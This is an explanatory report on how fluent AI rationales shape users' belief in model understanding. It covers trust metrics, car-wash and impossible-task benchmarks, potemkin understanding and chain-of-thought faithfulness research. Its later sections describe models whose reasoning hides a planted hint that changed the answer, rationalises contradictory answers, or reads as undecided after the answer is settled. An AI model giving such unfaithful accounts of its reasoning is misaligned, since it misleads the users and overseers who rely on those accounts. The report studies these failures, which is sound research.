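# How fluent reasoning text affects what people believe a language model understands

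## What is the claim, and how can it be tested?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now often give a rationale with their answers. A rationale is any text that supports the answer, such as a list of steps or a paragraph of reasons. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study whether rationales help people spot mistakes. They also study whether rationales lead people to believe that the model understands its subject, and whether people are right to believe it.

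Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a glass of water, full to the brim with an ice cube floating in it, will overflow when the ice melts. The chatbot wrongly answers yes, explaining that part of the cube is above the surface, that this part will turn to water and join the rest, and that a full glass has no room for more. A floating cube displaces its own weight of water, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the submerged ice took up, and the level doesn't change. Most of the chatbot's explanation is true. It leaves out only that ice shrinks as it melts, and a reader who doesn't already know why that matters will find nothing odd in the wording. Chatbots have made real mistakes of this sort, the best known being about whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

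The claim about such texts has three parts:

1. Readers take a fluent rationale as a sign that the model understands the matter.
2. The model does not understand it.
3. Readers' belief in the model's understanding therefore rises further than it should.

Experiments on people provide evidence on the first part of the claim, and tests of models provide evidence on the second. The third part requires both kinds of evidence, for the same model and the same subject. It doesn't follow from the other two, because someone who thought chatbots were just autocomplete may have a more accurate view after reading a good rationale, even one with a small error. The second part has to be tested separately for each model and subject, since a model may be reliable on questions about floating ice but very poor on questions about shadows.

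How to test whether a model understands something depends on what "understanding" means, and people use the word in at least two ways. In one sense, understanding displacement means applying the idea correctly across cases. If the ice cube has a small steel bolt frozen into it but still floats, the water level falls when the ice melts. If the glass is filled to the brim with very salty water, it overflows slightly. A model that has only learned the stock answer to the ice puzzle, that the water level doesn't change, will get both cases wrong. In the other sense, understanding is something inside the model, an internal representation of the glass, water and ice that it uses to work out what will happen. To test for that, researchers would have to agree on what counts as such a representation and then find it in the network.

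The first sense is easier to test, so this report uses it as the working definition. A model understands a concept, in this sense, to the extent that it applies the concept correctly across cases that differ in wording and circumstances. Someone who thinks understanding requires an inner picture can object that a model might pass because every variant appeared in its training text. Testing with newly written variants weakens that objection but doesn't remove it.

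### Which rationales people see

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) includes an example of each kind of rationale, all for the same integral from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The model, DeepSeek R1, had solved the integral correctly.

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. R1's long trace for the integral contains a symmetry trick, a doubt about the trick, a new derivation of it, line-by-line integration by parts, and finally some indecision about how to format the letter A. A trace summary is a shortened rewrite of a trace. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote this one under instructions to stay below 250 words. The summary replaces the integration by parts, where a mistake could go unnoticed, with "After performing the necessary calculations".

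A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer is fixed. To get one, Palod and colleagues gave a third model the question and R1's answer and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For a two-sided explanation, also called dual or contrastive, they asked for reasons for and against the answer. The answer to the integral was right, so the case against it consists largely of mistakes someone might have made, such as a sign error that would have led to option B.

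Palod and colleagues report that chatbot users at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly see summaries of a model's reasoning, if they see any reasoning at all, and the companies' developer documentation is consistent with this. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, the readable "thinking" text is always a summary written by a different model, and no setting returns the raw trace. Anthropic's newer models return no thinking text unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and offers summaries on request. Google describes its summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". These documents cover the interfaces that other firms use to build products, and a company's own chat app may display something different.

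By contrast, the Chinese developer DeepSeek returns the chain of thought alongside the answer in its *Thinking Mode*, which is on by default. Models with downloadable weights also expose their traces. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote in August 2026 that the length and confusion of these traces were probably a good reason to keep them separate from what users normally see.

Summaries are tidier, and they can sound like a person. Google's sample, for a simple quadratic equation, includes "My gut tells me to try factoring". OpenAI's sample, for a question about the capital of France, opens with "I'm looking at a straightforward question". If readers take fluent text as a sign of understanding, phrases like these seem well suited to making them believe the model understands, though neither company presents its sample as a test.

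In much everyday use, there may be no separate reasoning to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a fast default model for people on the free plan, who can select "Think" for harder questions. Those who leave it off probably see only the justification in the answer itself, which is in effect a post-hoc explanation when it follows the verdict. Even a complete trace may not show all of the model's reasoning. Semafor's *OpenAI's new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra does more of its reasoning outside the English text that people can follow. This bears on faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the answer, which is a separate question from how the rationale affects readers.

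### Belief and behaviour

The person with the ice cube may react to the rationale in several ways. They may come to think that the model understands how floating things behave, which is attribution of understanding. They may become more willing to depend on the model in general, which is trust. They may feel surer that this particular answer is right, which is confidence. Or they may act on the answer by putting a towel under the glass. Acting on or accepting an answer is reliance, and it is overreliance here because the answer is wrong.

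Following a language model's answer doesn't show that a reader thinks more highly of the model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. The definition of trust it uses is a psychological state, a willingness to be vulnerable based on positive expectations of others' actions. Reliance is behaviour, and people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload, avoid risks or find out what it can do. The paper also describes accounts of reliance in which the decision depends on how likely users think the system is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right, and what is at stake. Readers might therefore follow an answer because little is at stake. A rationale full of confident physics could also make them doubt their own hunch, so that they accept the answer without thinking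 any better of the model.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because a physics teacher might think the model understands buoyancy fairly well and still reject this answer.

Large records of real conversations have the same limitation. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies to chatbot answers by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the answer. Of 368,644 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 per cent asked for support or disputed the answer. The other 71 per cent or so count as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without a visible check or challenge. A user who confirmed the answer elsewhere would be in the same category as one who believed it without checking. Biswas and Lin warn against reading private trust into the labels.

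Researchers can ask people directly in laboratory studies what they think a model understands, but the results depend on the questions used. After each answer, Palod and colleagues had participants judge whether it was correct, rate their confidence in that judgement, and rate their agreement with "I trust the AI system's outputs". A participant who is certain that the model is wrong should also report high confidence, so higher confidence does not necessarily mean greater belief in the model. Participants who saw a rationale also reported whether it helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. This measures their own understanding of the model, but Palod and colleagues did not ask them whether the model understood the problem.

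Other researchers measure attribution itself. The experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) asked 470 people which mental capacities they believed language models have. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separate attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from attributions of experience, such as emotions and consciousness, and investigate whether either affects trust. Understanding, in the working sense, falls under intelligence, so a person can think that a chatbot understands physics without thinking that it feels anything.

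### Measuring acceptance

Most experiments measure whether readers accept answers, so the standard scores need exact definitions. These scores can be defined for a reader who accepts or rejects each answer in a set that includes both right and wrong answers.

- Acceptance of right answers, H, is the number of right answers accepted divided by the number of right answers.
- Acceptance of wrong answers, F, is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by the number of wrong answers. It measures overreliance.
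- False trust, the name that Palod and colleagues use, is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by the number of all answers accepted.
- Judgement accuracy is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers rejected, divided by the number of all answers.

An invented example shows how differently these can behave. A model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right. The same reader judges them with no rationale, then with rationales that merely persuade, then with rationales that carry real information about which answers are right. (Assume that nothing carries over from one round to the next.)

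| | No rationale | Persuasive | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 50 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| All answers accepted | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| False trust | 45% | 47% | 27% |
| Judgement accuracy | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| d′ (defined below) | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.37 |

Total acceptance is the least useful row because it is 55 both with no rationale and with the informative rationale, even though the reader judges far better with the rationale. Compared with no rationale, persuasive rationales lead the reader to accept twenty more answers, ten right and ten wrong, so judgement accuracy does not change. Whether that is harmful depends on what the answers are for. Accepting ten more wrong answers to get ten more right ones is a fair trade for film recommendations but would be a terrible one for drug doses.

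False trust and acceptance of wrong answers can also move in opposite directions, as they did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. Post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2 to 58.0 per cent, but they raised acceptance of right answers much more, from 60.4 to 74.0 per cent. The share of accepted answers that were wrong therefore fell from 47.3 to 43.9 per cent. The paper's introduction describes post-hoc explanations as increasing false trust, although they reduced it by the paper's own formula.

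What one would like is a score for discrimination, how well the reader tells right answers from wrong ones, that doesn't move just because the reader has become more agreeable. Psychologists use d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.3) is about −0.52. The measure assumes that each answer seems more or less plausible to the reader, who accepts those above some threshold. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A reader who can't tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0. In the example, the informative rationales raise d′ from 0.25 to z(0.8) − z(0.3), or about 1.37. The small rise under persuasive rationales means little, because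 each d′ is based on 100 judgements and has a sampling error of about 0.25.

Acceptance data can't show whether a rationale makes every answer look more plausible or makes the reader less demanding without changing how plausible the answers look, because both effects produce identical values of H and F. The difference matters for the claim because finding answers more plausible is a change in belief, whereas becoming less demanding might be fatigue.

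The results also depend on how often the model is right. Palod and colleagues made exactly half of the answers wrong because, they argued, people who trust everything do well with a nearly perfect model, and all rationales then look fine. If the invented reader's acceptance rates stay the same but 90 of the 100 answers are right, persuasive rationales raise judgement accuracy from 59 to 75 per cent. The reader is hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but agrees more often with a source that is usually right. An experiment with half the answers wrong is therefore good at exposing weak discrimination, but it overstates the harm credulity would do with a more reliable model.

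### Measuring belief

Calibration is how closely a reader's confidence in answers matches how often they are right, so it covers degrees of belief as well as yes-or-no judgments. If a reader is well calibrated, 80 per cent of the answers they give an 80 per cent chance of being right should be right. A rough overall score is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right. If half the answers were right and persuasive rationales raised the reader's average confidence from 55 to 75 per cent, overconfidence would grow from 5 to 25 percentage points. Good calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who gave every answer in that set a 50 per cent chance would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't use those ratings to decide which answers to accept.

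All of these scores concern answers that the reader has already seen, but attribution of understanding, in the working sense, is a belief about future cases. A direct test would have people read the rationale about the ice cube and predict how many of ten new puzzles about floating objects the model will solve. Researchers would then give the model those puzzles. Suppose people predict six without the rationale and eight with it. If the model solves five, the rationale has increased their overestimate from one to three. If the model solves nine, the rationale has made their prediction more accurate, even though the answer it gave was wrong.

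## Can a model argue well about a physical situation it gets wrong?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots "I want to wash my car", said the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post spread, and researchers have since put this question and many like it to dozens of models.

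Models that wrongly recommended walking to the car wash gave reasons that were good when taken singly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich summarizes the usual argument in one line, which says that "50 meters is a short distance", that "walking is more efficient", and that it saves fuel and is better for the environment. These claims are all true, though walking is more efficient only for getting a person to the car wash. The argument omits that the car has to get there too. Once that premise is added, the other reasons stop mattering because walking leaves the car behind.

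If the user had wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash instead, the model's answer would be right, and every reason could stay the same. The model has in effect made a sound argument about a different errand, so a reader who checks its sentences one at a time won't find the mistake.

A minority of wrong answers mention the car. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) sorted the failures of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 70 per cent relied on the short distance and about 20 per cent on side benefits such as saving fuel. The remaining 10 per cent or so acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking. One told the user to drive the car through the wash bay on arrival, even though the car would not be there.

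### How models did on the question

Wunderlich asked 53 models the question through Opper, a service that connects to many companies' models, and required each to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 chose to drive. Over ten tries, five models were right every time (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4), 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right. The firm Rapidata asked 10,000 people to make the same choice, and 71.5 per cent said drive. Only seven of the models did better than that.

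Some of the right answers had terrible reasons. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories, that producing the food to replace them takes energy, and that driving 50 metres therefore pollutes less. In all ten repeats, Sonar wrote much the same essay but concluded "walk". Because the argument accompanied both answers, it doesn't help a reader choose between them.

The scores are also hard to interpret. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right ten times out of ten, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times. The small model may have taken the car into account, or it may tend to answer "drive" whenever a question mentions a car. Repeating a single question can't distinguish between these explanations.

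Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, set out to separate them. They began with seven models whose weights anyone can download, because with such models a researcher can read off the exact probability of each answer. Their score is the log-odds of walking:

s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A positive score means that "walk" is the more likely answer, a negative score means that "drive" is, and 0 means that the two are equally likely. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ran from +2.2, meaning "walk" was about nine times as likely as "drive", to +13.8, meaning it was about a million times as likely. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4.

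Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. For coffee, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash it is always to drive, so a model whose answer really depended on the car being there would have a negative score at every distance. None of the models produced that flat line. The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee curve in all seven, only lower:

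s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. It switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it still favoured walking to a car wash one kilometre away. The errand influenced the answer, but only as one consideration weighed against the distance. Even GPT-OSS-120B's score changed with distance. It got the car wash question right because its preference for walking was already weak for coffee 10 metres away.

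Hiding parts of the question gave results that supported the same conclusion. Hiding the distance shifted every model towards driving. Hiding the goal, or replacing "get my car washed" with "buy a coffee", generally had a smaller effect, and its direction varied. Li and colleagues treat this as rough evidence because the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement text.

These scores have two limitations. The coffee question never mentions a car, so part of the shift towards driving may come from the word "car" rather than from any understanding of what a car wash requires. The scores also measure only the answer a model would give immediately, before writing any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving by this measure, but it chose walking nine times out of ten when Wunderlich asked it for a choice with a reason.

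### Questions with the requirement removed

To test models for which only the text is available, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday scenarios. In each pair, one version contains an unstated requirement, and the other changes a few words to remove it. For example, one pair has a couch in the first version and a lamp in the second, and only the couch is too heavy to carry. They kept a pair only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the best action in each version and that action differed between the two. Ten models answered every question seven times, and the table shows four of those models.

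| | Missed a requirement that was there | Applied a requirement that wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 39% |
| Human raters | 4% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, which includes only the questions in the left-hand column. But it answered as though the requirement still applied in 18 per cent of the cases where it had been removed. All ten models made this mistake more often than the opposite one. Some of their right answers on ordinary tests therefore probably come from a tendency to choose the more cautious option, and a written reason about the car or the couch would look just as convincing in those cases.

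The car wash type of question, where some object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. When the requirement was present, the models chose correctly 73 per cent of the time on these questions and 92 to 100 per cent of the time on the other types. GPT-5.4 scored 47 per cent on the car wash type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46 per cent of the time on average.

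In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on impossible tasks. Their 1,145 questions ask for help with tasks such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, using a lighter 50 metres under water, or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each includes numbers that could prompt a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't then provide a plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed on 54.8 per cent of the questions, GPT-5.5 on 45.5 per cent and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.7, on 8.8 per cent. Even Opus 4.7 worked through the task without objecting 31 per cent of the time. The models did worse on questions that contained more numbers.

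Wu and colleagues made the question set difficult by design. They rewrote questions that had not fooled a strong model and kept versions that did, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The results do show that models from the first half of 2026 could produce detailed, orderly plans for things that nobody can do.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked about the fact alone. Every model answered more than 90 per cent of these questions correctly. They conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That is convincing for the cases they re-tested, but in those the model had already mentioned the problem. The result doesn't cover answers that never mentioned it, which made up 41 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's answers.

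### Is the test unfair?

One complaint about the question is that the user never says where the car is, so it might already be at the car wash. This ambiguity may explain some of the failures, but not all of them. In one experimental condition, Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was parked in the driveway. The model's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 20, so 14 answers were still wrong. Ambiguity also doesn't fit the pattern of answers very well. Someone who assumed that the car was already at the car wash would have no car to drive at any distance, yet the six models that recommended walking at 100 metres all switched to driving when the car wash was far enough away.

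People get the question wrong too. More than a quarter of Rapidata's respondents said walk, probably because they read the question quickly or tapped a button without much thought, rather than because they don't understand what happens at a car wash. The trained raters in the study by Li and colleagues chose the right action 96.5 per cent of the time when a requirement was present, although that figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to decide which questions to keep. So a single wrong answer is weak evidence that a person or a model doesn't understand the situation. Being wrong in all ten repeats, as 33 models were, is much stronger evidence, and so is a curve that slopes the wrong way across 14 distances.

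The objection with the most evidence behind it is that the result depends on the prompt. Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions, with these results:

| Instructions to the model | Right answers, of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and her car | 6 |
| Adviser, plus four reasoning steps | 17 |
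| Adviser, plus steps and facts | 19 |
| All of these, plus simulated retrieved background | 20 |

The four steps require the model to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result before giving advice, but they contain no information about cars. Jo found that the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Even without instructions, the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time when Jo asked "How will I get my car washed if I am walking?", though that question contains most of the answer.

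The improvement didn't hold in a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 the adviser prompt with the four steps, and it answered correctly in all 100 trials. When Jo placed the same steps inside the 60-line prompt of an interview coaching app, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to state its conclusion before it has reasoned. One answer opened with "Short answer: Walk." but ended by telling the user to drive. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also asked for short answers and told the model to play a job candidate, and Jo didn't test these instructions separately.

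These results show that the models can produce the relevant fact, which rules out the simplest version of the claim, that they don't have it. They can also connect the fact to the question if something makes them state the goal first. But a model whose score goes from 0 to 100 per cent depending on its instructions only partly understands the situation, in the working sense, and people who type the plain question into a chatbot get its answer without the help of those instructions.

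It is also unclear what the prompts improve. Jo never asked the gift card version of the question, so the four steps might have made the model favour driving in general. However, all 100 right answers from Sonnet 4.6 included the fact that the car must be there, which is evidence against this. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on four models using their paired questions. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly helped the model tell the two versions apart, and the improvement was only four percentage points. Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first made it more likely to apply requirements that weren't there.

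### Potemkin understanding

A person who can explain clearly what a haiku is can usually recognise one. School exams rely on links like this because no exam can cover every case. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) work out when a test of a model can validly rely on the same kind of link.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a way of understanding a concept as a function f that sorts every possible example into valid (1) or invalid (0). One such function, f\*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and their mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will repeat that mistake across haikus and give the wrong definition when asked. Examiners can therefore pick a small set of questions, called a keystone, to test whether a person understands the concept.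 Any person who answers all of them correctly must have f = f\*.

The inference depends on which mistakes people make. If a model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it may pass the keystone while f still differs from f\* elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, fills in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and recognises when asked that the word doesn't rhyme.

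"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. Even when they had defined a concept correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. When judging whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. The paper reports this failure rate as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing.

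A second test measured how often models contradicted themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did so in only about 2 per cent, but it applied the concepts no better than the other models did.

These numbers would mean more with a human comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood a concept wouldn't make such mistakes, but they didn't give the tasks to people who had passed the definition test. Some of the tasks look hard. In one, models had to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum showed particular psychological biases. Behavioural scientists supplied the right answers, but plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy might disagree with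 them about a given post. The failures on rhyme are more persuasive because nearly anyone can check them.

None of the 32 concepts was physical, and the models tested are now old, but the reason a good explanation can mislead also applies to the car wash. If a friend explained buoyancy well, we could reasonably expect sensible answers about boats, because people who can do one can usually do the other. We would have to test whether the same is true of a model.

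### Where things stand in late 2026

Some models no longer show several of the failures described above. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro already answered the plain car wash question correctly every time in February. Li and colleagues ran the paired questions on model versions available in July. The five strongest missed a requirement at most 4 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two versions of a question apart about as well as the human raters did. Some of this may be memory, because the car wash question was famous by then and could have entered the training data. The models still tended to apply requirements where there were none, and most still had trouble with objects that have to be at the destination.

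None of these studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The evidence on the newest models comes mostly from robot tests, where they have improved quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent over a year, then to 43 per cent in the three months to November. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems built specifically for robots.

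Some of the new successes require working out what will happen to real objects. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a test of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots. In one task, the robot has to pull a towel to bring a distant toy within reach, and in another, tilt a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6 per cent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 per cent. The newer model also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed before on this test. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler gave models control of a real Toyota on a course marked out with cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way round on the best of its three attempts.

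Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives the most detailed picture of what still fails. It tests language models by having them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice rounds, keeps only the notes and code it has written, and then faces ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart as a conveyor delivered it. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no laundry ended up in the washing machine.

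A model that fails at laundry may still understand the task. It may identify exactly where a shirt should go but be unable to put it there with three-fingered hands. Success at the physical tasks is also limited evidence of understanding. Artificial Analysis tells the model what to achieve, such as putting the dish in the rack, whereas the car wash question is hard because the user leaves the crucial requirement unsaid, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on the abacus is good evidence that it can add on an abacus in a room it hasn't seen before, but rather weak evidence about whether it would tell someone to walk to a garage to have their car's tyres changed.

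## Does the visible reasoning show how the answer was reached?

Perplexity's Sonar gave the same essay about calories and pollution with both answers to the car wash question, so the essay can't have determined which answer it gave. Someone who saw the essay only once would probably still take it for the model's reason.

A rationale is plausible if readers find it a convincing route to the answer, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the melting ice cube won't make the glass overflow, and explains displacement. It may have worked out the answer that way, or it may have recalled the stock answer to a famous puzzle and added the explanation that usually comes with it. The text could be identical in both cases, so readers can't tell from it which happened. Even so, *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter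 of recent papers using chain of thought treat it as a way of interpreting the model.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the reasoning trace. If the prompt can also influence the answer directly, the trace may have little to do with the result. To test for this, researchers either add something to the prompt and see whether the trace mentions it, or alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

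### Planting a hint

Hint tests go back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman put cues in prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the reasoning text gave other reasons for those answers and didn't mention the cues.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a large version of this test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted option, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The trace did so in 69.7 per cent of 10,276 switches.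 The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged the hint about an earlier conversation least often, at 35.5 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of judging the same traces gave 82.6 per cent overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here but 39 per cent in a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, and Young thinks more explicit hints and a more generous judge explain part of the gap.

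Omissions from the final answers matter more to ordinary users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the admission, but the final answers may leave out the hint simply because they are short and nobody asked for a list of influences. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

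Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with an unfaithful one. A trace could leave out the hint and still describe real work on the problem. Many of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other tests, more than half of them in some models. That is a good reason not to call every omission a fabrication. But a reader of such a trace still wouldn't learn that the hint changed the answer.

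Some models also rationalise without any planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and separately whether the salt flat is south of the river. The model usually answered no to both. For the river, it correctly compared hemispheres. For the salt flat, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Someone who read only one of these traces might find it convincing.

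Across 4,834 such pairs, GPT-4o-mini showed this inconsistency in 13.5 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget showed it in only two pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that this could look like rationalising. Their test also detects only a tendency to favour yes or no, so a low score doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

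### Altering the steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, tested traces one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the trace there and measured how far this moved the probability of the model's original answer. They did so once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers altered as well, because a step that is redundant when everything before it is right might still rescue the answer when something is wrong. The score is the average size of the two effects:

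score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

On competition maths problems, about 35 per cent of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, a very large model, scored 0.005 or less, meaning that altering one of them moved the probability by at most half a percentage point on average. Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative. When they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another model's traces, accuracy fell only slightly, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly ruined it.

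"Decorative" may be too harsh for some of these steps, since a person who checks a sum and finds it correct also leaves the answer unchanged. But in one of the paper's examples, the earlier numbers were wrong and the model did not use a correct check that appeared in the text.

How much the text matters also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used three methods to predict models' final answers partway through their traces. They made the models answer immediately, trained probes (small classifiers) to predict the answer from the models' internal activity, and had another model identify the answer from the text so far. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well from near the start, long before the model reading the text could. On graduate-level science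 questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. DeepSeek-R1 apparently settled on its answers to the easy questions early, even though its text continued to read as undecided, while its answers to the hard questions developed as it wrote.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that probes may detect only the option that the model is about to name. Just before one small model mentioned a wrong option, their probe identified that option 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer only 22.1 per cent, close to chance. But the final answer was easier to detect in a setting more like that of Boppana and colleagues, and forced answers don't depend on probes. The result for easy questions therefore probably stands.

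In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) changed the models' internal activity directly. They studied how models decide whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes detect the choice before the trace began. Pushing the activity toward the opposite choice reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and test, and the trace often justified the new choice.

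### The AI narrative test

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can pick out the parts of a model's reasoning text that affect what the model does.

Levy and colleagues removed one sentence from a reasoning trace, left the others in place and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence depended on the removed one. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random variation couldn't cause the difference. Another model rated how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers kept only the clear cases.

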